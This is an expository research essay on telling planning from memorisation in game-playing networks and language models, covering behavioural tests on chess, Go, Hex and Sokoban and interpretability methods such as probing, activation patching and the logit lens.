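Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which chess positions the large language models have read. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, got round this by estimating familiarity from how the positions came about. They made three sets of 500:

- **Familiar:** opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
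- **Intermediate:** positions reached by ten random moves from each side, none of them in the database.
- **Unfamiliar:** boards with both kings and up to ten other pieces a side, scattered at random.

They scored each move by how much it worsened the position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns):

loss = min(max(0, value before the move − value after it), 1,000)

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 12 centipawns per move in familiar positions and 299 in unfamiliar ones, about 25 times as much. At each model's lowest reasoning setting, the average loss rose from 14 to 729 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 35 to 830 for Claude Opus 4.6. These averages count an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns.

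The researchers also tested a known planner, Leela Chess Zero, with two seconds of search per move. Its average loss ranged from 3.9 centipawns in its best set to 53.7 in its worst, nearly a fourteenfold difference. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's loss rose about sixteenfold. It would be hard to tell the search program from the language model by the relative increase alone, although Leela played far better in every set.

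Another problem with the relative drop is that it can lead to a different conclusion from the absolute drop. Moderate reasoning improved GPT-5's moves in all three sets, but the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar losses grew from 16 to 25. Pleiss and colleagues argue from relative gains like these that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. In absolute terms, however, reasoning reduced the loss by roughly 550 centipawns a move on the scattered boards and by 40 in the openings, where losses were already small. Neither comparison is clearly the right one. GPT-5 also wrote about five times as many tokens (words or parts of words) for the scattered boards, as one might expect of a player that has to calculate because it can't rely on recognition.

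Scattered boards are unusual in ways besides being unfamiliar. The player to move was in check in 54 per cent of them, compared with 0.4 per cent of the familiar positions, and few moves are legal in check. Positions with check accounted for 57 to 97 per cent of the illegal moves on scattered boards, depending on the model. When they weren't in check, the models were still more likely to make illegal moves on scattered boards than in the intermediate set, but the difference was smaller.

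Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, because the rules don't become harder in unfamiliar positions. Illegal moves bear on planning, since a player who misapplies the rules will also get the consequences of moves wrong. But a player who makes only legal moves isn't necessarily planning, because a network could learn the rules perfectly and still choose moves by rule of thumb. The models were also mostly tested with little reasoning, and companies have since released stronger ones.

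### New games

A game nobody has played before seems to be an even stricter test. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning language models on twelve small video games whose rules the players had to discover. The best models reached their first win on a level in about as many steps as people did. People solved 75 per cent of the levels, and the most successful model solved 65 per cent.

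The researchers also trained two game-playing networks on each game. EfficientZero learns a model of the game and plans with tree search, while DDQN is model-free. Both needed orders of magnitude more experience than people. The researchers then scored how far each system's times to a first win were from people's, with zero being a perfect match. EfficientZero scored 3.22 and DDQN 3.07, while the language model closest to people scored 0.28.

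EfficientZero, which plans, and DDQN, which doesn't, perform similarly in this comparison because it mainly measures how fast a player learns the rules. EfficientZero can't plan well until it has learned a model of the game. But after a first win on a level, EfficientZero took a median of 40 steps for each further win on that level, compared with 189 for DDQN and 32 for people.

The language models took between 45 and 88 steps, for a reason similar to what happened with the chess experts. After a win, some models replayed the whole winning route, even when they had described a shorter one in their reasoning. In levels where other characters move unpredictably, the smaller models failed to react when those characters were in new places. This failure was rarer in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models. Restarting a level with one character moved is therefore an easy way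 to test whether a player is repeating a remembered solution.

### Planners that fail in unfamiliar positions

Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, tested known planners on altered boards. In the game, two players try to get four in a row on a 7-by-7 grid with one square blocked by a brick. The first player can force a win wherever the brick is. The researchers trained an AlphaZero program with the brick in the centre, then moved the brick one square diagonally. Its opponent was a minimax program that looked two plies ahead and scored every line of four squares by a hand-written rule.

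When it played first, AlphaZero won all 100 games with the brick in the centre and lost all 100 with the brick moved. The results were the same whether it used no search, 100 simulations per move or 1,000. Plain Monte Carlo tree search, which has no network and judges positions by playing random moves to the end, won 51 of 100 games against minimax on both boards.

The researchers then tried all 49 brick positions. Playing first, AlphaZero won 28.4 per cent of games with 100 simulations per move and 74.3 per cent with 1,000. Search helped a great deal on average, even though it made no difference on the first board tested. A version trained with three different brick positions won 90.4 per cent with 100 simulations and 98.6 per cent with 1,000.

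Minimax won every game it started, partly because its scoring rule works wherever the brick is. It generalised best in the experiment despite searching only two plies. The planner that generalised worst searched deeper, but used a network that had seen only one board.

KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a network with tree search, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent purely to exploit it. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it doesn't play Go well by ordinary standards. The opponent leads KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human players can learn this strategy and use it without a computer's help.

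More search made KataGo harder to beat in this way but didn't solve the problem. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, training against a succession of new attackers, and changing the type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but freshly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

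The estimates that guide KataGo's search mislead it, as AlphaZero's did in the altered mazes. Rings like these are rare in normal games, and if the network misjudges them, it also misjudges most of the positions that the search reaches. Search corrects the mistake only when it gets far enough ahead for the capture to become obvious. Losing in an unfamiliar position therefore doesn't prove that a system didn't search. Even a network without a search program can find the right move and still play a wrong one. In one of Leela's networks, the solutions to some puzzles appear in the middle layers but not in the final output.

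Game designers can also mislead players without making the position unfamiliar. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) used four games in which the obvious reward leads away from the best result. In one, flowers are worth more the longer the player leaves them to grow. In another, the player must give points to a banker and wait to get a larger sum back. The researchers trained a model-free network on these games and compared it with six planning programs, which had an accurate simulator but only 40 milliseconds per move.

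The network fell for most of the traps. As it became faster at collecting flowers, its score dropped, because the flowers no longer had time to grow. But in three of the four games, at least one planner did worse than the network. In the investment game, the network averaged 69.6, five of the six planners scored between 1.0 and 17.5, and the sixth scored 190.1. With so little time, planners can't search far enough ahead to find a delayed reward either. Bontrager and colleagues' games therefore show how far ahead a player's choices take account of rewards, and a trained habit can take account of more distant rewards than a short search can.

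### Pairs that look alike

In most of these experiments, the unfamiliar positions differ from the familiar ones in several ways, including difficulty. A better test would use pairs of positions that look almost the same and are equally familiar, but have different best moves because of a consequence several moves later. The altered chess problem used by Bilalić and colleagues comes close to this.

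Ladders in Go are natural examples. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture some stones with every move, and the other keeps extending them by one point, so the chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the attacker captures the chased stones. If it runs into another of the defender's stones, they escape and the attacker's position is usually ruined. An experimenter can make a pair of positions by placing a distant defending stone in the ladder's path on one board and well clear of it on the other. The area around the first move is identical on both boards, and the difference matters only after perhaps 30 plies. Tian and colleagues (2019) found that their Go network, ELF OpenGo, learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them.

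A player should pass a pair only if it chooses correctly on both boards. Someone who always starts the chase gets half the boards right and none of the pairs. With a network, the experimenter can also read the probabilities of the two candidate moves, A and B, and calculate

sensitivity = ln(P(A) / P(B)) on the first board − ln(P(A) / P(B)) on the second

Suppose A is the right move on the first board and B on the second, and the network gives A and B probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 on the first board and 0.55 and 0.35 on the second. Its sensitivity is 2.08 − 0.45 = 1.63. The network plays A both times and so fails the pair, but the distant difference has influenced its probabilities. A network that preferred A equally strongly on both boards would score zero. As in the maze test, the experimenter also needs control pairs, in which an equally large visible change doesn't affect the best move.

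The pairs should vary in how far away the consequence is and, separately, in how familiar both boards are. The table shows what three simple players would do.

| Player | Familiar, 3 plies away | Familiar, 9 plies away | Unfamiliar, 3 plies away | Unfamiliar, 9 plies away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches 5 plies | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Recognises patterns from training | passes | passes | fails | fails |
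| Scores nearby features only | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Pleiss and colleagues doubt that anyone could make unfamiliar positions that look just like familiar ones, because looking unusual is part of what makes a chess position unfamiliar. The design avoids this problem because boards need to match only within a pair. To compare familiar with unfamiliar pairs, the experimenter could follow Pleiss and colleagues' suggestion of using rare positions that can arise in real play, matched for material and the number of legal moves.

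Two further precautions follow from the failures of AlphaZero and KataGo. The consequence should end the game or win something the rules define, so that a searcher doesn't have to rely on a learned evaluation. The known planners should also include one that searches without a neural network.

A network could still pass by learning to follow a ladder's diagonal and check for a stone, without considering any other reply. This rule would work on unfamiliar boards at any distance. Some pairs should therefore depend on a choice partway through the sequence, such as a ladder in which the defender can escape only by capturing an attacking stone. The experimenter can write the diagonal rule as a small program and keep only the pairs on which it fails.

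## Do the tests give the right answer on networks whose workings are known?

Researchers can check a behavioural test on search programs, which are known to plan. To get a player known not to plan, they can build a network in which every weight has a known purpose. They can be certain how such a network works, but this method only produces simple players. For the trained networks that people want to test, researchers can examine the internal activity while the network picks a move, but they have to infer from that activity how it chooses.

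### Networks written by hand

In the study *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, language models wrote the weights of game-playing networks as numbers, working from the rules of each game. The networks never trained on any games. Their main building block is a unit that outputs 1 only when k conditions all hold. If each x is 1 for a true condition and 0 for a false one,

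output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ − (k − 1))

A unit with four conditions can detect three of the player's pieces in a line whose fourth square is free. It outputs 4 − 3 = 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 if any fails.

The network then adds up points for each legal move. In a simplified version, completing a four might earn 10,000 points, blocking the opponent's four 100, and playing near the centre up to 3. Each kind of point outweighs all the lesser kinds combined, so the network always puts completing a four first, blocking second and the centre last. It plays the highest-scoring move without working out how the game might continue.

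On the standard Connect Four board, such a network beat a random opponent in 99.8 per cent of games when it moved first and 99.5 per cent when it moved second. An Othello network won 86.3 and 87.5 per cent respectively. Both then played programs that searched four plies ahead in Connect Four and three in Othello, and lost all 1,600 games. The study attributes these losses to the lack of search, and its abstract says the searching opponent used the same evaluation as the network. But the account of the experiment describes a separately written evaluation, so the opponent may also have judged positions better.

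These networks play sensibly without planning, which makes them useful for checking tests. The ones that lost every game are too weak to compare with a good search program. But in the same study, Claude Opus 5, working from the same instructions, built an Othello network that won 50.8 per cent of its games against a program searching two plies ahead. The two players are about equally strong and only the program searches, so a valid test of planning should distinguish them.

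The study also includes non-planners that play perfectly. For the chess endgame of king and rook against king, Opus built a network that stores the precalculated distance to checkmate. This network is a small working example of Block's book of replies. It forces mate in at most 16 moves from all 175,168 legal positions with the rook's side to move. A version that used rules of thumb instead could force mate against every defence from only 8.66 per cent of those positions.

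Perfect play can take less storage than that. In a version of Connect Four with four columns, five rows and three in a row to win, another hand-built network plays perfectly from all 104,399 unfinished positions. It uses general rules and 751 stored corrections for the positions where the rules go wrong.

Hand-built networks are also useful for checking tests that use unfamiliar positions. They have no training set, so no position is more familiar to them than any other.

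A hand-built network isn't necessarily a non-planner. The one for king and queen against king looks one step ahead in a single pass, working out which squares the lone king could reach after each possible move. A researcher who needs a clear non-planner should choose a network whose rules refer only to the current position.

### Three ways to look inside

Researchers have mainly used three methods to examine trained game-playing networks. Probing means training a simple model to predict something, such as where a box will go next, from the network's internal activity. Activation patching means replacing part of that activity with activity from a slightly different game position and measuring how the network's choice changes. The logit lens sends a middle layer's activity straight to the output stage, which shows the move the network would choose if its computation ended at that layer.

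A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains some information, but the network may not use it. Patching, or otherwise deliberately changing the activity, can show that the information affects the choice. Neither method shows by itself how the network obtained the information.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Bush and colleagues probed a recurrent Sokoban network for two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The network's memory has 32 numbers for each square in each layer, and the probe read only those. The probe predicted both facts far better than a probe given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

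The researchers then tested whether the network follows these routes. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's directions to the network's memory to make it represent the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of levels where the choice was about the player's path, and in 80.6 per cent of those where it was about a box's path. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively.

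Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ordinary difficult levels. Their probe predicted the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. To change a prediction, they made the smallest change to the activity that would raise the probe's reading to a chosen level. If h is the activity, p the probe's weights and α the chosen level,

new h = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / (p·p)

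Suppose the activity is only two numbers, (2, 1), and the probe's weights are (3, 4). The reading is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. To raise it to 30, the researcher adds (3, 4) × 20/25, which changes the activity to (4.4, 4.2).

After such changes, the box moved in the new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. The changes often failed when the new direction would obviously have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. If they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

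These results show that the network stores a plan that influences its behaviour. They are weaker evidence that it searches, which requires forming several plans and comparing their outcomes. Bush and colleagues saw the network abandon blocked routes and reassign boxes to other targets, which they regard as signs of search. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but they found no sign that the network held several complete plans at once, and no probe that could read a plan's value.

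In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out from the weights how such a network builds its plans. Parts of its memory store future moves. The weights connecting these parts encode how each move changes a position, so a route can grow square by square from a box or a target. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route emerge.

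This network plans, because it works out where moves lead when it is choosing one. It does not need to compare the values of finished plans, which may be why the earlier study found no evidence of such a comparison. Its mechanism falls between the search programs and the simple settling rules that could also benefit from extra thinking steps.

In behavioural tests, networks of this design solve more levels when given extra thinking steps, handle more boxes than they were trained on and, in examples from Bush and colleagues, revise their routes when walls appear or disappear. These results agree with the internal evidence. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feed-forward Sokoban network, which a test based on thinking steps could not have assessed.

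### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's policy network is feed-forward too. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied it without its usual search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used puzzles that Leela solved but that were difficult for a weaker network, so that simple heuristics were unlikely to be enough.

Suppose White's best line is to sacrifice a knight on g6, let a pawn capture it and then give checkmate with a rook on h4. The network only has to choose the knight move. If it looks ahead, its activity for h4 should already affect that choice, even though the rook won't get there until two plies later.

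Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers could test this directly. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed a lot but the weaker network's hardly changed. They then took the numbers Leela computed for the altered board and copied them into its calculation for the original board, one square at a time. Changing the numbers for the square the player would move to on their second move (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect on Leela's choice of first move.

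Two other results support this. The researchers found components that carry information from the squares of later moves back to the square of the first move, and cutting one such link made the correct first move less likely. They also trained a probe that predicted the player's following move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines and found effects up to the seventh move. That count includes both players' moves and starts with the one about to be played, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves, and for the seventh the probe's accuracy was low, though still better than on an untrained network.

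The effects also depended heavily on the kind of position. The fifth move mattered a great deal in lines where the opponent kept capturing the piece that had just moved, but hardly at all in lines where the opponent's second reply went to a new square and the player then captured there. A general search procedure should handle both kinds of line, so the difference suggests a collection of more specialised mechanisms, although patching may detect some mechanisms more easily than others.

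Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. This is closer to evidence of search than a result about a single line, but it doesn't show that the network predicts the outcome of each line and compares them. The evidence is especially incomplete for the opponent's moves. Probes could read these moves from the network's activity, but patching did not show a significant direct role for a reply on a square of its own in any type of puzzle. Cruz suggests that information about the opponent's moves may act indirectly.

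The findings on Leela therefore show that the network looks ahead in some positions, with some evidence that it considers alternatives. They do not establish how much of this it calculates afresh and how much it recognises as a familiar combination of several moves.

### Solutions that never reach the board

A network's moves may not reveal that it looks ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes thousands of positions in which Leela's network finds the right move partway through its calculation but then plays a different one.

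The researchers applied the logit lens to each of the network's 15 layers. They checked that the results were meaningful by having the layers play a tournament against one another. The rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the complete network. The complete network solved 88.6 per cent of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, but an earlier layer had solved many of the ones it failed. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles.

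They then collected 8,648 difficult forgotten puzzles, using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They kept only puzzles in which the network, after the correct first move, gave each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50 per cent, so it could find the rest of the solution one move at a time. The same filters produced 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgotten puzzles make up about 27 per cent of the two sets combined.

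Look-ahead might fail in these positions, with the middle layers finding the answer by luck or by a simple rule. To test this, the researchers repeated all three of Jenner and colleagues' experiments. The squares of future moves had the same unusual influence as in solved puzzles. A probe read the player's following move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, cutting the single link from the later move's square to the first move's square had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other links in the same component together. In one position, cutting that link reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

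Look-ahead therefore seems to work normally in forgotten puzzles as a group, but it may not have produced the solution in every one. In puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the first choice just before the last layer, cutting the link removed that move from first place in only 29.9 per cent of cases. In the rest, other links or processes were enough to keep it there.

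In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves giving up material, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. The last layers shift the choice towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This is probably sensible in most games, but it is a mistake when a sacrifice wins.

To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers changed the activity near the end of the network so that its choices gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had solved. Random changes helped much less.

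This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the 71.7 per cent can't all count as recovered look-ahead. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often have aggressive solutions, so making the network more aggressive improves its guesses in puzzles generally.

A behavioural test that scored only the network's first choice would report no look-ahead in any of the 8,648 positions. The experimenter could reduce this error by also reading the move probabilities, since the correct move may keep a few per cent that depend on look-ahead. She could also compare the network's own scores for positions. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the output that predicts the game's result was more favourable after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This shows that the network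 can recognise the better position once it is on the board, but not that it looked ahead.

### Testing and probing the same ideas in Hex

Most of these studies began with one kind of evidence and added the other later. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) designed both kinds together for an AlphaZero program that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to connect two opposite edges.

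Hex players learn to recognise certain patterns. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. For each such pattern, the researchers made 100 boards on which the program would win if it answered correctly and lose otherwise. They also trained probes to detect the pattern in the network's activity.

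A probe can succeed by learning to recognise the pattern itself, even if the network contributes little. To control for this, the researchers moved every cell of each board to a new place, using the same rearrangement for all boards. The scrambled boards contained the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns. The researchers subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained on the scrambled boards from that of the ordinary probe. Two patterns that occur along the edges scored poorly on this measure because the scrambled boards were almost as easy to classify.

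By the end of training, the program used all the helpful patterns to win. Its behaviour began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues think the search discovered the patterns first and the network absorbed them later, as it learned to predict what the search would choose. Anyone testing only the whole program would therefore have credited the network with something only the search could do at that stage. The researchers avoided this by also scoring the network without search.

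Lovering and colleagues call success on a behavioural test "necessary" but "insufficient" for showing that a network has a concept. It is insufficient because, as they point out, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain on all the boards that tested helpful patterns, so a player could pass the test by interrupting the chain without understanding the particular pattern. Their experiment doesn't rule this out. They didn't change the network's activity to see whether its play changed, so they can't show that the patterns the probes detected caused the correct moves.

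The first part is harder to accept after the results on Leela, because a network can have look-ahead that affects its calculation and still play the wrong move. There is a different reason for caution with the Hex program, which filled cells that could no longer affect the result in 25 per cent of the relevant tests. It may not have learned which cells are useless, or it may have made the mistake because a player who is certain to win or lose has no reason to avoid a wasted move.

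### Errors in both directions

The table lists cases from this and earlier sections in which a behavioural result conflicted with strong evidence of how a player worked.

| Player | How it chooses | Behavioural result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akam and colleagues' reward-as-cue program | fixed rule | looks model-based on the two-step task | wrongly passes |
| Akam and colleagues' hidden-state program | inference and a fixed rule | looks model-based on the two-step task | wrongly passes |
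| Akam and colleagues' planner that trusts the latest transition | works out consequences | looks largely model-free on the two-step task | wrongly fails |
| AlphaZero in altered mazes | tree search | doesn't find the new route | wrongly fails |
| MuZero in Atari games | tree search | gains little from a larger search budget | wrongly fails |
| AlphaZero with the brick moved | tree search | loses every game it starts | wrongly fails |
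| Leela's policy network | look-ahead within a single pass | plays the wrong move in forgotten puzzles | wrongly fails |

Five of the seven errors are failures to detect planning or look-ahead. Such errors may not be more common in general, because most of the well-understood players in these experiments were search programs, and a test can wrongly detect planning only in a player that doesn't plan. Running the tests on the hand-built Othello and Connect Four networks would make the count fairer.

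The last row also differs from the others in the evidence for how the network works. Programmers wrote the search into AlphaZero and MuZero, but the claim that Leela's network looks ahead rests on probes and patching. A defender of behavioural tests can reply that these methods produce false positives too.

In the Sokoban experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the player's path. It was fairly accurate, scoring 72.3 out of 100, compared with 86.4 for the probe that predicted box movements. But when they changed the network's activity to alter the predicted path, the player's action changed to match in only 7.1 per cent of cases. Using the probe alone, a researcher would have concluded that the network steers by a plan of the player's steps, when it seems mainly to plan the movements of the boxes.

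Interventions can also mislead. In Bush and colleagues' experiment, random changes to the first layer produced the desired route in about a third of levels, though this varied greatly between sets of changes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that large changes could make the network act at random. A changed move is therefore informative only if it follows from the altered plan and random changes of the same size produce it much less often.

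The methods can also miss computations that a network performs. Cruz points out that patching may overlook an effect spread across many parts of a network. The failure to find a value probe in Sokoban is similarly inconclusive, because a network could compare plans in a form that a simple probe can't read.

Researchers could use hand-built networks to check these internal methods as well as behavioural tests. The endgame network that stores its answers would be a good control. Its moves lead to checkmate as efficiently as a perfect planner's, but it chooses them without working out a continuation. If a probe seemed to find the network's move after next in positions the probe wasn't trained on, the researcher would have to check whether the probe itself had learned to solve the endgame.
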